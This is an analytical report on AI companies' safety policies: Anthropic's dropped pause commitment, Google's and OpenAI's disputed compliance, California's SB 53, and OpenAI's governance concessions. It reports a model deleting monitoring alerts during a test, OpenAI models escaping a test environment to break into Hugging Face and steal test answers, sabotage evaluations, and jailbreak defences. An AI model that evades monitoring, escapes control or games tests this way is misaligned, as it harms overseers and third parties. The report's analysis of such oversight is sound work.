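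Habryka, Karnofsky's main critic, agreed entirely that Anthropic could not have kept this part of the promise. He had been telling Anthropic employees for years that the goal was unachievable, and they had told him to defer to people with more experience in security. But if Habryka, who describes his security background as amateur, could see the problem in advance, Anthropic had less excuse for making the promise. Karnofsky admitted that he too had thought the goal unachievable if powerful AI arrived very soon. He had supported it anyway, partly because he expected companies to push back against impossible requirements, and partly because he hoped they would eventually "figure something out".

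He also thought it had been a mistake to imagine a single threshold that a model would cross early enough to prevent serious danger but late enough for the evidence to persuade the world. On biological risk, Anthropic had been stuck between those two points for more than nine months, and a company that warned of danger at that stage would seem to be raising a false alarm.

To aysja, this was a reason for more caution, because no company can know that it is acting safely if nobody can measure the risk, and removing the thresholds does not help. Chris Painter of METR feared a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises gradually and no single moment sets off an alarm. Karnofsky's point shows that the thresholds were a poor way to convince governments, but it is much weaker evidence that they were a poor way for Anthropic to restrain itself.

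Karnofsky's most revealing argument was that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to conclude that the company's models lacked the relevant abilities or that its safeguards were on track. He did not think the company had made any unreasonable judgments, but he wished the pressure were not there.

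In aysja's view, this cast serious doubt on Anthropic's ability to govern itself, and the company had responded by removing the consequence of an unwelcome result. Karnofsky answered that he had meant ordinary psychological pressure, such as reluctance to admit a mistake, not pressure from executives. That makes the problem less sinister but no easier to solve, since people often don't notice such pressure in themselves.

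Anthropic could instead have let outsiders decide when a model had crossed a threshold. Karnofsky explained that impartial reviewers were hard to find because many Anthropic employees are friends with people in the AI safety community and may become major donors to the nonprofits best qualified to review the company. These obstacles are serious, but they are a better explanation for a slow start to outside review than for dropping the pause.

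Finally, Karnofsky argued that impossible goals motivate people badly. He suggested that a 5K runner will finish faster by trying for a personal best than for a world record. Under the old policy, Anthropic had built strong defenses against jailbreaks for biological weapons because the goal was difficult but achievable, and staff across the company knew that its leaders wanted it. The goals for ASL-4 were so distant that the only options seemed to be long shots and ordinary incremental work.

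Habryka doubted that the jailbreak defenses were much of a success because he believed anyone could defeat them with about ten hours of effort. Other commenters pointed out that his example involved a chemical weapon, which those defenses did not cover. Someone involved in the test said a later method, which did work for biology, had taken about 40 hours and that the weakness had since been patched. Habryka accepted that he might be wrong. On this evidence, Karnofsky was probably right that the policy led Anthropic to build better defenses than it otherwise would have, though a determined group might still get past them.

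### Whether Anthropic could have made the promise more feasible

Karnofsky wrote that he might think differently if there were strong political will to treat AI like nuclear power and slow it down as much as safety required. I.M.J. McInnis, a commenter whom Mowshowitz quotes, objected that Anthropic helps create or weaken that political will. McInnis argued that Amodei had opened many of his essays by dismissing the possibility of a pause, and that a pause would become more feasible if he told the public it was possible and desirable. McInnis added that if competition was forcing Anthropic to give up measures that were good for human survival, the company should be "screaming from the rooftops" about it.

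One critic had expected Anthropic to weaken its commitments and was more saddened by what looked like Karnofsky's refusal to take responsibility for getting AI regulated. Another noticed that Karnofsky agreed with the statement "We can't leave this up to the companies", but said so two-thirds of the way through a very long post. A defender of Anthropic replied that the company supported regulation, funded political groups that did too, opposed a ban on state AI laws and was trying out external review. The critic credited Anthropic for opposing the ban but argued that none of these measures would force it to hold back a dangerous model.

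Karnofsky had also argued for modest, achievable practices on the grounds that lawmakers find it much easier to require what companies already do. Mowshowitz pointed out that the same reasoning counts against abandoning commitments, because once the leading safety-minded company gives up a promise, lawmakers can no longer cite that promise as something the industry already accepts.

Another comment under Karnofsky's post questioned whether the law was as far behind as he had suggested. Under the European Union's code of practice, developers may proceed only if they use their own safety frameworks to judge that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. If so, a company that weakens its framework may also weaken the legal requirement.

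The critics did not show that louder advocacy from Anthropic would have produced laws strong enough to restrain its rivals, and one company has limited influence over Congress. But Karnofsky was wrong to treat the political environment mainly as something Anthropic had to adapt to. By the autumn of 2026, the heads of several AI companies, including OpenAI, were calling for a slowdown.

### How both sides can be right

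The X user 1a3orn observed that critics of the rewrite tended to use deontological language, about duties and broken promises, while its defenders used consequentialist language, about which choice would do the most good. Habryka replied, "I think both are right!" He argued that Anthropic was right to abandon the old policy because it was unworkable, but that people should hold the company accountable for breaking its promise.

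Habryka wanted Anthropic to stop building more powerful models and campaign for a pause, but not because of the old policy. If it paused for that reason, he said, it would look as though the company had sabotaged itself with a foolish promise and now wanted to hold everyone else back. Mowshowitz added that essentially nobody was asking Anthropic to keep the promise purely because it had made one. The two sides disagreed more about what Anthropic owed for changing course than about what it should do next.

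A roofer who promises to finish by Friday should not send workers up in a storm on Thursday. He still owes the customer an explanation and perhaps some money for the delay, since she may have arranged her week around the promise. And if the storm was already in the forecast when he made the promise, he shouldn't have made it.

The two kinds of argument do overlap, because lost trust is itself a consequence. A simplified example shows how much it can matter. Suppose a firm has promised to pause when its safeguards are not ready, and they aren't. Each cost below is in percentage points of the chance of a catastrophe, and all the numbers are invented. If the firm pauses, a less careful rival takes the lead, which adds 2 points. If it continues, its own model adds some risk. It also becomes less believable, which means that it can do less to prevent a catastrophe later, for instance by warning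 a government. Pausing is the less harmful choice if:

*risk added by the firm's model + value of being believed later > 2*

| Risk added by the model | Value of being believed later | Total cost of continuing | Cost of pausing | Less harmful choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | Continue |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.5 | 2 | Pause |
| 3 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 2 | Pause |
| 3 | 2 | 5 | 2 | Pause |

In the first row, which is close to Karnofsky's view of Anthropic, the firm should continue, so the promise was unworkable. But continuing still lowers the score by half a point because of lost trust, and the table leaves out people who took a job or gave support because of the promise. They have lost as much as they would have if the firm had broken its word for a bad reason.

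In the second row, the model is no more dangerous than in the first, but being believed later is worth more, and that alone makes pausing the better choice. Someone who thinks avoiding catastrophe will depend on agreements between companies might put Anthropic here. In the last two rows, the model is so dangerous that the firm should pause even if it never promised to. The promise could still be useful, because the firm may be tempted to underestimate the danger.

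A fairly small error can change whether the firm should pause. In the first row, it should pause if its model really adds more than 1.5 points of risk, and the firm estimates the added risk itself, which is why the pressure Karnofsky felt matters so much. The harm from pausing can change too. If the firm's advocacy helped pass a law that restrained its rival, that harm might fall from 2 points to 0.8, and pausing would be better even in the first row. McInnis's objection was essentially that Anthropic had treated the harm from pausing as fixed.

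How a firm breaks its promise also matters. Suppose that in the second row it warns people early, admits fault and makes amends, and so loses only 1 point of trust instead of 2. The loss from continuing would then be 1.5 points, less than the loss from pausing. Accountability therefore helps a firm that has good reasons to change course, as long as the apology hurts the firm enough that people do not expect another broken promise next year.

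### What each kind of argument asked of Anthropic

If the problem was an unworkable promise, Anthropic needed to redesign its policy, with goals it could reach and tests it would be less tempted to misjudge. If the problem was a broken promise, it owed an apology, some form of compensation and a candid account of what had happened, as well as a better policy.

Compensation is the hardest of these to define, and the critics mostly spoke of accountability without proposing a remedy. Paying individuals would be impractical because few have come forward. Anthropic could instead do more for the cause that people thought they were supporting, for example by campaigning for a pause that applied to every company, as McInnis wanted. It could also be candid about when it began to doubt the promise and what it had allowed its staff to tell recruits.

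Anthropic mainly answered the arguments about feasibility. In its announcement, it admitted that parts of its original plan had not worked and said the policy "was always planned to be a living document". It did not apologize or mention that its employees had described the pause commitment as firm. In version 3.4, five months later, it still explained the change as a response to a collective action problem. Karnofsky and Thomas did admit fault, but were speaking for themselves.

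Anthropic was more candid about the future. It announced that it was giving up the commitment before it had to choose between pausing and breaking its promise, and Mowshowitz thanked the company for that. It also said that its Roadmap goals were not "hard commitments", which should prevent some of the same confusion. But it still calls its promises about what it will do if its competitors are careful "commitments". Karnofsky described those passages as an attempt to signal the company's intentions.

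## Complaints that Google and OpenAI did not follow their own commitments

Critics accused Google in 2025 and OpenAI in 2026 of breaking safety commitments that the companies had not revised. Google had released a powerful model without the safety report it had pledged to publish, and OpenAI had released one without safeguards that its Preparedness Framework appeared to require. Google's pledges were voluntary, but by the time OpenAI released its model, California had made it illegal for a large AI company to break its own published framework.

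### Google's late model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and promoted it as its most capable model yet, but did not publish a model card (Google's name for a system card). On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that this appeared to violate two sets of promises. Google and other AI companies had promised at a White House meeting in July 2023 to publish reports on their significant new models. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, Google had also signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which cover how companies assess severe risks and what they disclose about them.

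Google published a six-page model card later in April, which one AI governance expert called "meager" and "worrisome". A Google spokesperson told Fortune that any suggestion the company had reneged on its commitments was "inaccurate". Google had released the March version as a "preview", and said a more detailed technical report would follow when the final version was fully available.

Google had some reason to wait, since a model may change during a preview and a full report can soon be out of date. But the public was already using the model, and calling it a preview did not reduce any danger it posed. Google could have published the six pages in March and the longer report later. OpenAI relied on a similar distinction that April, when it released GPT-4.1 without a system card because it did not consider the model "frontier".

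### The letter from British lawmakers

Google's critics raised the issue again in August. PauseAI, which campaigns to halt the development of more powerful AI, had its British members email their representatives, and 60 UK lawmakers from several parties signed an open letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The signatories, who included former defence secretary Des Browne and digital rights campaigner Beeban Kidron, accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of 'breach of trust'*). According to TIME, they wrote that the release "sets a dangerous precedent".

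UK lawmakers wanted Google to clarify its commitments on deployment and on working with government testers, and to publish a specific timeline for its safety reporting, according to MLex's *Google DeepMind accused of breaking AI safety commitments by UK lawmakers* (2025).

In a background document, PauseAI said Google had violated the spirit of commitment I, on assessing risks, because its first safety report came almost a month after the release and did not mention outside testing. It also said Google had explicitly violated commitment VIII, on explaining outsiders' role in assessments, by not stating whether governments had tested the model, even when reporters asked. Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the model card on 28 April but did not name them. Its later technical reports, up to June, did not name them either.

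PauseAI was right to claim only a breach of the spirit of commitment I, because that commitment sets no publication date. Its second accusation is stronger, because commitment VIII does not oblige a company to let governments test its models, and Google could have met it by saying in one sentence whether any had. Google might answer that mentioning outside testers counts as an explanation, since the commitment does not specify how much detail to give, but that mention explains little.

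The April edit may have been a response to the reporters' questions, though it addressed only some of them. Fortune's article may also have led Google to publish the model card sooner, but Google did not credit its critics and may have planned to publish it then anyway. After January 2026, California law required Google to publish reports promptly, so prompt publication became poor evidence that the lawmakers' letter had worked.

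### One sentence in OpenAI's framework

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software, on 5 February 2026. Sam Altman called it the company's first model to reach "high" for cybersecurity, Fortune (2026) reported. Under the April 2025 framework, a High rating calls for security controls and for safeguards against misuse by customers. For cybersecurity, there is also a requirement about how OpenAI uses the model inside the company. OpenAI put the risk and the requirement in neighboring columns of a table:

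| Column | Wording |
|---|---|
| Risk of severe harm | "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", models that can get around OpenAI's sandboxes or monitoring could compromise its ability to deal with all other risks |
| Safeguards | OpenAI must have safeguards "against misalignment" that reach its High standard before any "large-scale internal deployment" |

Long-range autonomy means that a model can carry out a long series of actions, such as a complete cyberattack, without a person directing it.

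The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required, as Nolan (2026) reported on 10 February in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*. The group read the framework's safeguards column literally, as requiring these safeguards before OpenAI uses a model rated High for cybersecurity widely inside the company. OpenAI thought the safeguards were required only if the model also met the condition in the risk column, long-range autonomy. It believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not, so it concluded that the framework did not require the safeguards.

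OpenAI had given this interpretation on the day of the release. In its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company wrote that it had "recently realized" its wording was ambiguous and could suggest that every model rated High for cybersecurity needed the safeguards. It promised to state its intended meaning more explicitly in future versions of the framework.

That interpretation has some logic. Safeguards are meant to address the risk listed beside them, so if the risk arises only when a model is autonomous, a less autonomous model may not need them. But other parts of the framework favor the Midas Project's reading. OpenAI already had a separate provision requiring a report on misalignment safeguards for any model with long-range autonomy and a High rating in any category. If the cybersecurity requirement also applied only to autonomous models, it would add little.

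The framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the arguments OpenAI can use to show that it has dealt with the danger of a misaligned model. OpenAI could therefore have accepted that the requirement applied and argued that GPT-5.3-Codex satisfied it because the model could not act alone for long. The Safety Advisory Group would then have had to judge a written case for the safeguards. OpenAI avoided that step by treating the same argument as a reason the requirement did not apply.

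Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, accused OpenAI of claiming ambiguity instead of admitting that it had not followed its plan. "It doesn't look ambiguous to me," he wrote. The Midas Project added that OpenAI had a duty to clear up any ambiguity before the release. This is a strong objection of principle because OpenAI noticed the problem in time to write about it in the system card, so it could have amended the framework before the release or adopted the safeguards until it did.

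### How OpenAI judged the model's autonomy

Even if OpenAI's interpretation was correct, it needed good evidence that the model lacked long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it had no robust tests for this and relied on substitutes, such as a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts had confirmed the conclusion. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global rankings for completing tasks on its own.

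The test results were mixed. GPT-5.3-Codex succeeded in 12 attacks across 15 simulated computer networks, compared with 8 for its predecessor, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still making progress on hard security problems after tens of hours of analysis. But it solved none of the security company Irregular's challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

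During one simulated attack, the model set off so many alarms that the test environment locked it out. The model then found a key in a log file, used it to get into the alarm system, and deleted the alerts. The disputed requirement was about models that can get around monitoring, and the incident showed some of the skill needed to do that. It was not misalignment, because the testers had told the model to attack the network.

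Apollo Research tested how well the model could sabotage AI research when told to. The model scored 0.88 out of 1, up from 0.75 for GPT-5.2. Apollo found little deceptive behavior, but noted that such gains "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". OpenAI relied partly on an argument of this kind to explain why it did not need the safeguards.

OpenAI was also less cautious about autonomy than about cybersecurity. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule out that the model had reached that level. Its tests for autonomy were weaker, but it did not rate the model High there because it had no evidence that the model had reached that level. If it had applied the cybersecurity standard to autonomy, it would probably have adopted the safeguards.

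As a partial safeguard, OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of such models for five months, and the results suggested that GPT-5.3-Codex was unlikely to act against its developers' wishes. But OpenAI reviewed the model's actions only afterward, and conceded that this monitoring would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal use. If the Midas Project interpreted the framework correctly, OpenAI almost certainly fell short of it.

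### The complaint after the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI told Nolan that it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws". The California Attorney General's office said it could not confirm or deny an investigation.

In July 2026, two OpenAI models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, renewed the complaint in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), asking, "where are the safeguards now?" The models had reportedly worked on their own for days, so they seemed to have the long-range autonomy that OpenAI had said was missing in February.

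Critics also asked whether the models had reached the Critical level, at which the framework requires a halt to development. Calvin thought the unreleased model looked "awfully like" a Critical one. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that if the breach did not reach the threshold, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked. Johnston agreed that the models seemed to have reached it but acknowledged that this was open to dispute, because one part of the definition covers previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the models might not have exploited the most severe kind. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the threshold. It said it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and would publish a technical report.

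The breach showed the danger of making safeguards depend on a company's estimate of what its model can do. Constantin reported that OpenAI had underestimated the unreleased model and left it out of its new monitoring. Applying the requirement to every model rated High for cybersecurity, as the Midas Project interpreted it, would have made that mistake less likely. The breach does not prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy five months earlier, because that was an older model.

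OpenAI then strengthened its safeguards for internal use, and by November it said it was testing models' alignment and closely monitoring their behavior inside the company. This is close to what the Midas Project said the framework had always required. OpenAI credited the breach and Astra for the change, not the complaint. Although the complaint identified the weakness first, the breach is more likely to have caused the change. OpenAI does not appear to have published the promised clarification of its framework by early December 2026.

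### What California's law requires

SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies in full to a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Under State of California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, such a company must:

- publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and comply with it
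- review the framework at least once a year
- publish any material change within 30 days, along with a justification
- publish a report on each new frontier model no later than its release, with summaries of its risk assessments
- avoid materially false or misleading statements about whether it is following the framework, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith

State of California's *California § 22757.15* (2025) sets a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, and allows only the Attorney General to sue to collect it. For the smallest company the law fully covers, the fine for one violation is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, but a company rushing to release a model worth billions would probably worry more about the publicity and the lawsuit than about the fines.

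*California SB 53* (2025) would have helped Google's critics that year. It defines deployment as making a model available to others for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate it. Google could argue that a preview is mainly for evaluation, but not very convincingly after advertising the model to the public. The law also requires a report describing the extent to which outside evaluators took part. That covers much of what PauseAI wanted to know, although a company might still avoid saying which evaluators were from governments.

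SB 53 still allows companies to weaken their frameworks. They have to publish the change and give a reason, but the law does not set a standard for the reason or require anyone's approval. The duty to explain might have covered a change OpenAI made in 2025, when it reduced its tests of fine-tuned models without saying so in its changelog. But someone would have had to show that the change was "material", a word the law does not define.

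A company can also change what its framework requires in practice by reinterpreting it. If OpenAI's note about GPT-5.3-Codex altered a requirement, the company arguably had to publish a modified framework and a justification by 7 March 2026, but it didn't have to publish either if the note only clarified what OpenAI had always meant. Companies therefore have a new reason to describe changes as clarifications, and outsiders can rarely prove what a company originally meant.

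SB 53 is much narrower than an earlier bill that California's governor vetoed in 2024. A California Assembly analysis called the law a "very light-touch approach" focused on transparency. Johnston called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets". Under SB 53, a company can choose its own safety plan and revise it when necessary, as long as it follows the plan and is honest about it.

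### Separate frameworks for the law

In its February complaint, the Midas Project assumed that the Preparedness Framework was the framework the law required OpenAI to follow. In May 2026, OpenAI named its new Frontier Governance Framework, which does not contain the disputed requirement, as its framework under SB 53. In the new document, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model if the remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels, but it describes most of its risk tiers for loss of control as "exploratory". A watchdog would find it harder to show that OpenAI had violated this document than that it had skipped a particular safeguard.

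Anthropic also has a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and treats its Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. The legal duty to follow a framework and justify changes to it therefore doesn't apply to the Responsible Scaling Policy. Because Anthropic had made its pause commitment in that policy, it could drop the commitment in February 2026 without having to justify the change to California.

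There are fair reasons to keep two documents. SB 53 covers the risk of a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The Preparedness Framework's threshold is much higher. Companies may also set more ambitious goals in their voluntary policies if missing one cannot lead to a lawsuit. There is no evidence that OpenAI was trying to avoid complaints like the one it had faced three months earlier.

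Companies can now put their strongest commitments in voluntary policies, which the state cannot directly enforce. Critics still have one legal argument, because SB 53 also bans materially misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. The ban extends beyond the compliance framework, so it could cover a false claim about a voluntary policy. But proving that a company misled people is harder than proving that it missed a requirement, especially because the law makes an exception for good faith.

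### Complaining to the public and to a regulator

A complaint to the public can be about anything, including the spirit of a promise, so PauseAI did not need to show that Google had broken a law. Anyone could judge Google's response, but Google could dismiss the accusation as "inaccurate" without showing why. The 60 lawmakers gave the complaint more prominence, but they signed as individuals and could not make Google produce documents.

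Under SB 53, a critic needs to identify a specific breach, and only the Attorney General can take it to court. A company that could be sued has to choose its words more carefully. OpenAI gave the Midas Project a detailed defense of its interpretation, while Google had offered its critics little more than a denial. OpenAI had written most of that defense before the complaint, perhaps because it had already considered its legal position.

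The public may learn very little from a complaint to a regulator. California does not appear to have announced any action over GPT-5.3-Codex by early December 2026. The Attorney General's office would not discuss possible investigations, so outsiders cannot tell whether it rejected the complaint, was still looking into it or never opened a case. A watchdog that wants to warn people about a model already in use cannot rely on this process alone.

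SB 53 also gives the public a way to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. The office must review reports from companies but only "may" review those from the public. A company's failure to follow its framework is not in itself a critical safety incident, a term defined mostly by deaths, injuries and catastrophic damage. The definition also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. Whether even the Hugging Face breach qualified is debatable.

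Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the office must publish an annual summary with the details anonymized and combined. The law firm Steptoe explains that whistleblowers inside a company can sue if it retaliates against them, which gives employees one advantage over outside critics.

Legal enforcement may also make companies less candid. In October 2024, Anthropic voluntarily disclosed four ways it had fallen short of its policy. A company that did the same for its legally binding framework would give the Attorney General evidence against itself. OpenAI may have believed its wording was ambiguous, but it also had a legal reason to say so instead of admitting a breach.

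In August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI called on California to strengthen SB 53, which it had lobbied against the year before. One expert told Fortune (2026) that the company might want to help prevent a catastrophe, but that stricter rules could also hold back its competitors. Supporting stricter rules could also reassure regulators and investors. The reversal came much sooner after the breach than after the Midas Project's complaint.

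## Three positions that companies withdrew or revised under pressure

Critics of safety frameworks obtained clarifications and some disclosure, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic restored a commitment it had dropped. The two companies did make concessions on three other matters. OpenAI released former employees from agreements that forbade them to criticize it, and it gave up a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business. Anthropic promised to revise a draft AI law it had been circulating in Congress.

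| | Who had leverage | Main demand | Time until the company moved | Cost to the company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exit agreements, 2024 | Current and former staff | Let former staff keep their equity and speak freely | Six days | Little money, but more public criticism |
| Restructuring, 2024–25 | Two state attorneys general | Keep the nonprofit in control | Four months | Some freedom from oversight, and a risk to billions in investment |
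| Draft bill, 2026 | Members of Congress | Make dangerous models easier to block and leave state laws alone | Three days for a promise, with no new text after seven weeks | Almost nothing at first |

### OpenAI's exit agreements

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a nondisparagement clause, a promise not to criticize the company. Kelsey Piper described the terms for Vox on 17 May, in a report that Willison (2024) quotes. The promise lasted for life, and former employees broke the agreement even by acknowledging that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, a stake in the company that they had already earned and that was probably worth millions of dollars.

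The report came out the same week that Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's research on controlling very capable AI, left the company. People were already asking why safety researchers kept leaving and saying so little about it. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had quit because he no longer expected OpenAI to behave responsibly, did speak about it. He said he had given up what would probably have been a huge sum to leave without signing.

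Altman responded the next day, a Saturday. Getahun's *Sam Altman addresses 'potential equity cancellation' in OpenAI exit agreements* reports that he said OpenAI had never enforced the provision and that he hadn't known about it. He took the blame in his post, which Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces, and called it "one of the few times i've been genuinely embarrassed running openai".

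OpenAI's defense that it never took anyone's equity is weaker than it sounds, because a threat to take millions of dollars from people if they speak can keep them quiet without being carried out. OpenAI would have had to act only against someone who spoke anyway. Altman had promised that people would keep their equity, but his apology left the nondisparagement clauses in force, so anyone who had signed was still under contract not to criticize the company.

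Piper published a second report on 22 May, this time with documents. In two cases she had reviewed, OpenAI had given departing employees seven days to decide whether to sign. Altman's signature was on company papers that gave OpenAI broad power over employees' equity. This made his claim of ignorance harder to accept, though he may not have read the papers closely.

The next day, six days after the first report, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", whether or not they had signed. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that the company was also releasing most of them from the clauses and had told current staff. The exceptions were agreements in which OpenAI had also promised not to disparage the employee.

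Some people doubted that the release was as wide as it seemed. A commenter in *openai fallout*, a LessWrong discussion, pointed out that OpenAI had not said it was releasing everyone. It could have left out the best-known safety researchers without anyone finding out, because anyone still under the contract was forbidden to mention it. But Piper, who had spoken to many of the people involved, was confident that OpenAI had widely retracted the contracts, and former employees began to confirm publicly that they had received the message.

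OpenAI's control over share sales remained a smaller problem. Its shares did not trade on a stock exchange, so former employees could usually sell their equity only in sales that the company organized. If OpenAI could exclude its critics from those sales, they would keep their equity but be unable to sell it. In June, CNBC reported that OpenAI had changed its rules to treat current and former staff alike.

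This is about as clear as evidence of influence gets. OpenAI reversed its policy completely, Altman was openly replying to the report, and no new law or competitor's action explains the timing. The people with the most leverage were probably those still working at OpenAI. A large part of their pay was in equity, and they had just learned that the company claimed the power to cancel it when they left. An AI company will soon have trouble keeping researchers who doubt that their pay is secure. Critics of a safety framework rarely have this kind of leverage, because employees lose no money when a company weakens a capability threshold.

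The demand was also easy to state and to check. Former employees knew whether they had a letter releasing them, so OpenAI could not have satisfied them with softer wording. Complying cost the company little money, because by its own account it had never planned to use the provision. But it also left people who knew the company well free to criticize it. Jacob Hilton, a researcher, had signed an agreement to protect his equity, and OpenAI released him from it that May. Less than a year later, he was one of twelve former employees who went to court to oppose the company's plans.

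### OpenAI's plan to end nonprofit control

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit. In 2019 it created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, to raise money, and capped what investors could earn. The first investors could make up to 100 times their money, and anything beyond the caps would belong to the nonprofit. The nonprofit's board used its control to dismiss Altman in November 2023, though he returned within days.

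In December 2024, OpenAI proposed to give up this arrangement. The business would become a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance shareholders' interests against a stated public purpose. It would run its own affairs, while the nonprofit would own shares in it and fund charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science. OpenAI argued that it needed far more capital than it had once imagined, and that investors providing that much wanted ordinary shares.

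Investors had also set deadlines. SoftBank, which led the $40 billion funding round that OpenAI announced in March 2025, could cut the total to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of the year.

The twelve former employees filed their brief in April 2025, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought to stop the change. They were not parties to the case, but courts may accept arguments from outsiders with relevant knowledge. They told the court that OpenAI's leaders had described nonprofit control as essential to its mission and had used it to recruit people who might otherwise have gone elsewhere. People later made much the same objection to Anthropic's 2026 rewrite.

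Later that month, more than 30 people signed *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the nonprofit in control. They included legal scholars, former OpenAI employees and the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton. Dozens of California charities and community groups had already appealed to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Some of them wanted OpenAI to hand over its charitable assets to an independent organization.

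It mattered a great deal that these people were writing to attorneys general, who supervise charities and can sue one that abandons its purpose or gives up its property for too little. OpenAI's nonprofit was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, so both states had authority over it. Even if OpenAI had expected to win such a case, it could hardly have finished it before SoftBank's deadline.

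On 5 May 2025, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control, a decision it said it made after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the offices of both attorneys general. The change was substantive, and OpenAI attributed it to these discussions, though Musk's lawsuit may also have contributed. In March, a federal judge had refused to block the restructuring but had offered to hold an early trial, so OpenAI faced a second legal risk. But the company's explanation cited the attorneys general, whose consent it needed.

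OpenAI kept the rest of the plan, including turning the business into a public benefit corporation and removing the caps on profits. It negotiated the details with the two states for almost six months and completed the restructuring on 28 October.

| | Structure from 2019 | Plan of December 2024 | Terms of October 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of the business | Nonprofit's board | The new corporation itself | The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, appoints and can remove the corporation's directors |
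| Nonprofit's share of the gains | Everything above investors' caps | Shares, with the amount to be decided | About 26 percent of the shares, and a right to more if their price rises more than tenfold after 15 years |
| Caps on investors' profits | Yes | No | No |
| Safety | Nonprofit's board has the last word | No special provision | A Foundation committee can halt a release, and on safety the directors may consider only the mission |

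Critics won the demand they had pressed hardest and also got new safety terms. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which oversees the Preparedness Framework, can order OpenAI to hold back a model even if it meets the company's published risk standards. The corporation's directors may not consider shareholders' profits when they decide questions of safety and security. OpenAI must also tell the attorneys general in advance about significant changes to its governance. These are commitments to state officials, so OpenAI cannot rewrite them on its own as it can a safety framework.

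They lost on the money. Under the old caps, the nonprofit would have received most of the wealth if OpenAI became as valuable as its founders hoped. It now has about a quarter of the shares, worth some $130 billion when the deal closed. If OpenAI's growth is ordinary, the nonprofit may be better off with the shares than under the caps. But the caps existed for the case of exceptional growth, where the public's claim is now much smaller.

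The nonprofit's control was also weaker in practice than it looks in the table. When the new structure took effect, every director of the Foundation except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the corporation's board. The Foundation can dismiss the corporation's directors, but most of them were also its own directors. The people who agreed to this structure were running both organizations at the time, and whether nonprofit control restrains OpenAI depends on them.

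The demand to keep the caps on investors' returns was no vaguer than the demand to keep the nonprofit in charge, so precision alone does not explain why only the second succeeded. The attorneys general insisted on nonprofit control but allowed the caps to be removed. I suspect this was partly because investors would accept a nonprofit that appointed the directors, but not a limit on their returns. SoftBank paid its full share of the investment by the end of 2025, so OpenAI gave up some independence without losing the money it had restructured to get.

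### Anthropic's leaked draft bill

In June 2026, Amodei called for a law requiring companies to test their models for dangers in cybersecurity, biology, loss of control and automated AI research, and said the government should be able to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices. The draft dismayed many people who had welcomed the June proposals.

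Anthropic at first defended the draft bill. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), a spokesperson said that the bill represented the framework the company had been promoting since June and consisted of "sensible policies we believe Congress should act on".

Under the draft, the Commerce Department could stop a model only by going to a federal court. It would have to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Stanciuc (2026) explains in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, and that no other federal agency or official could suspend a model.

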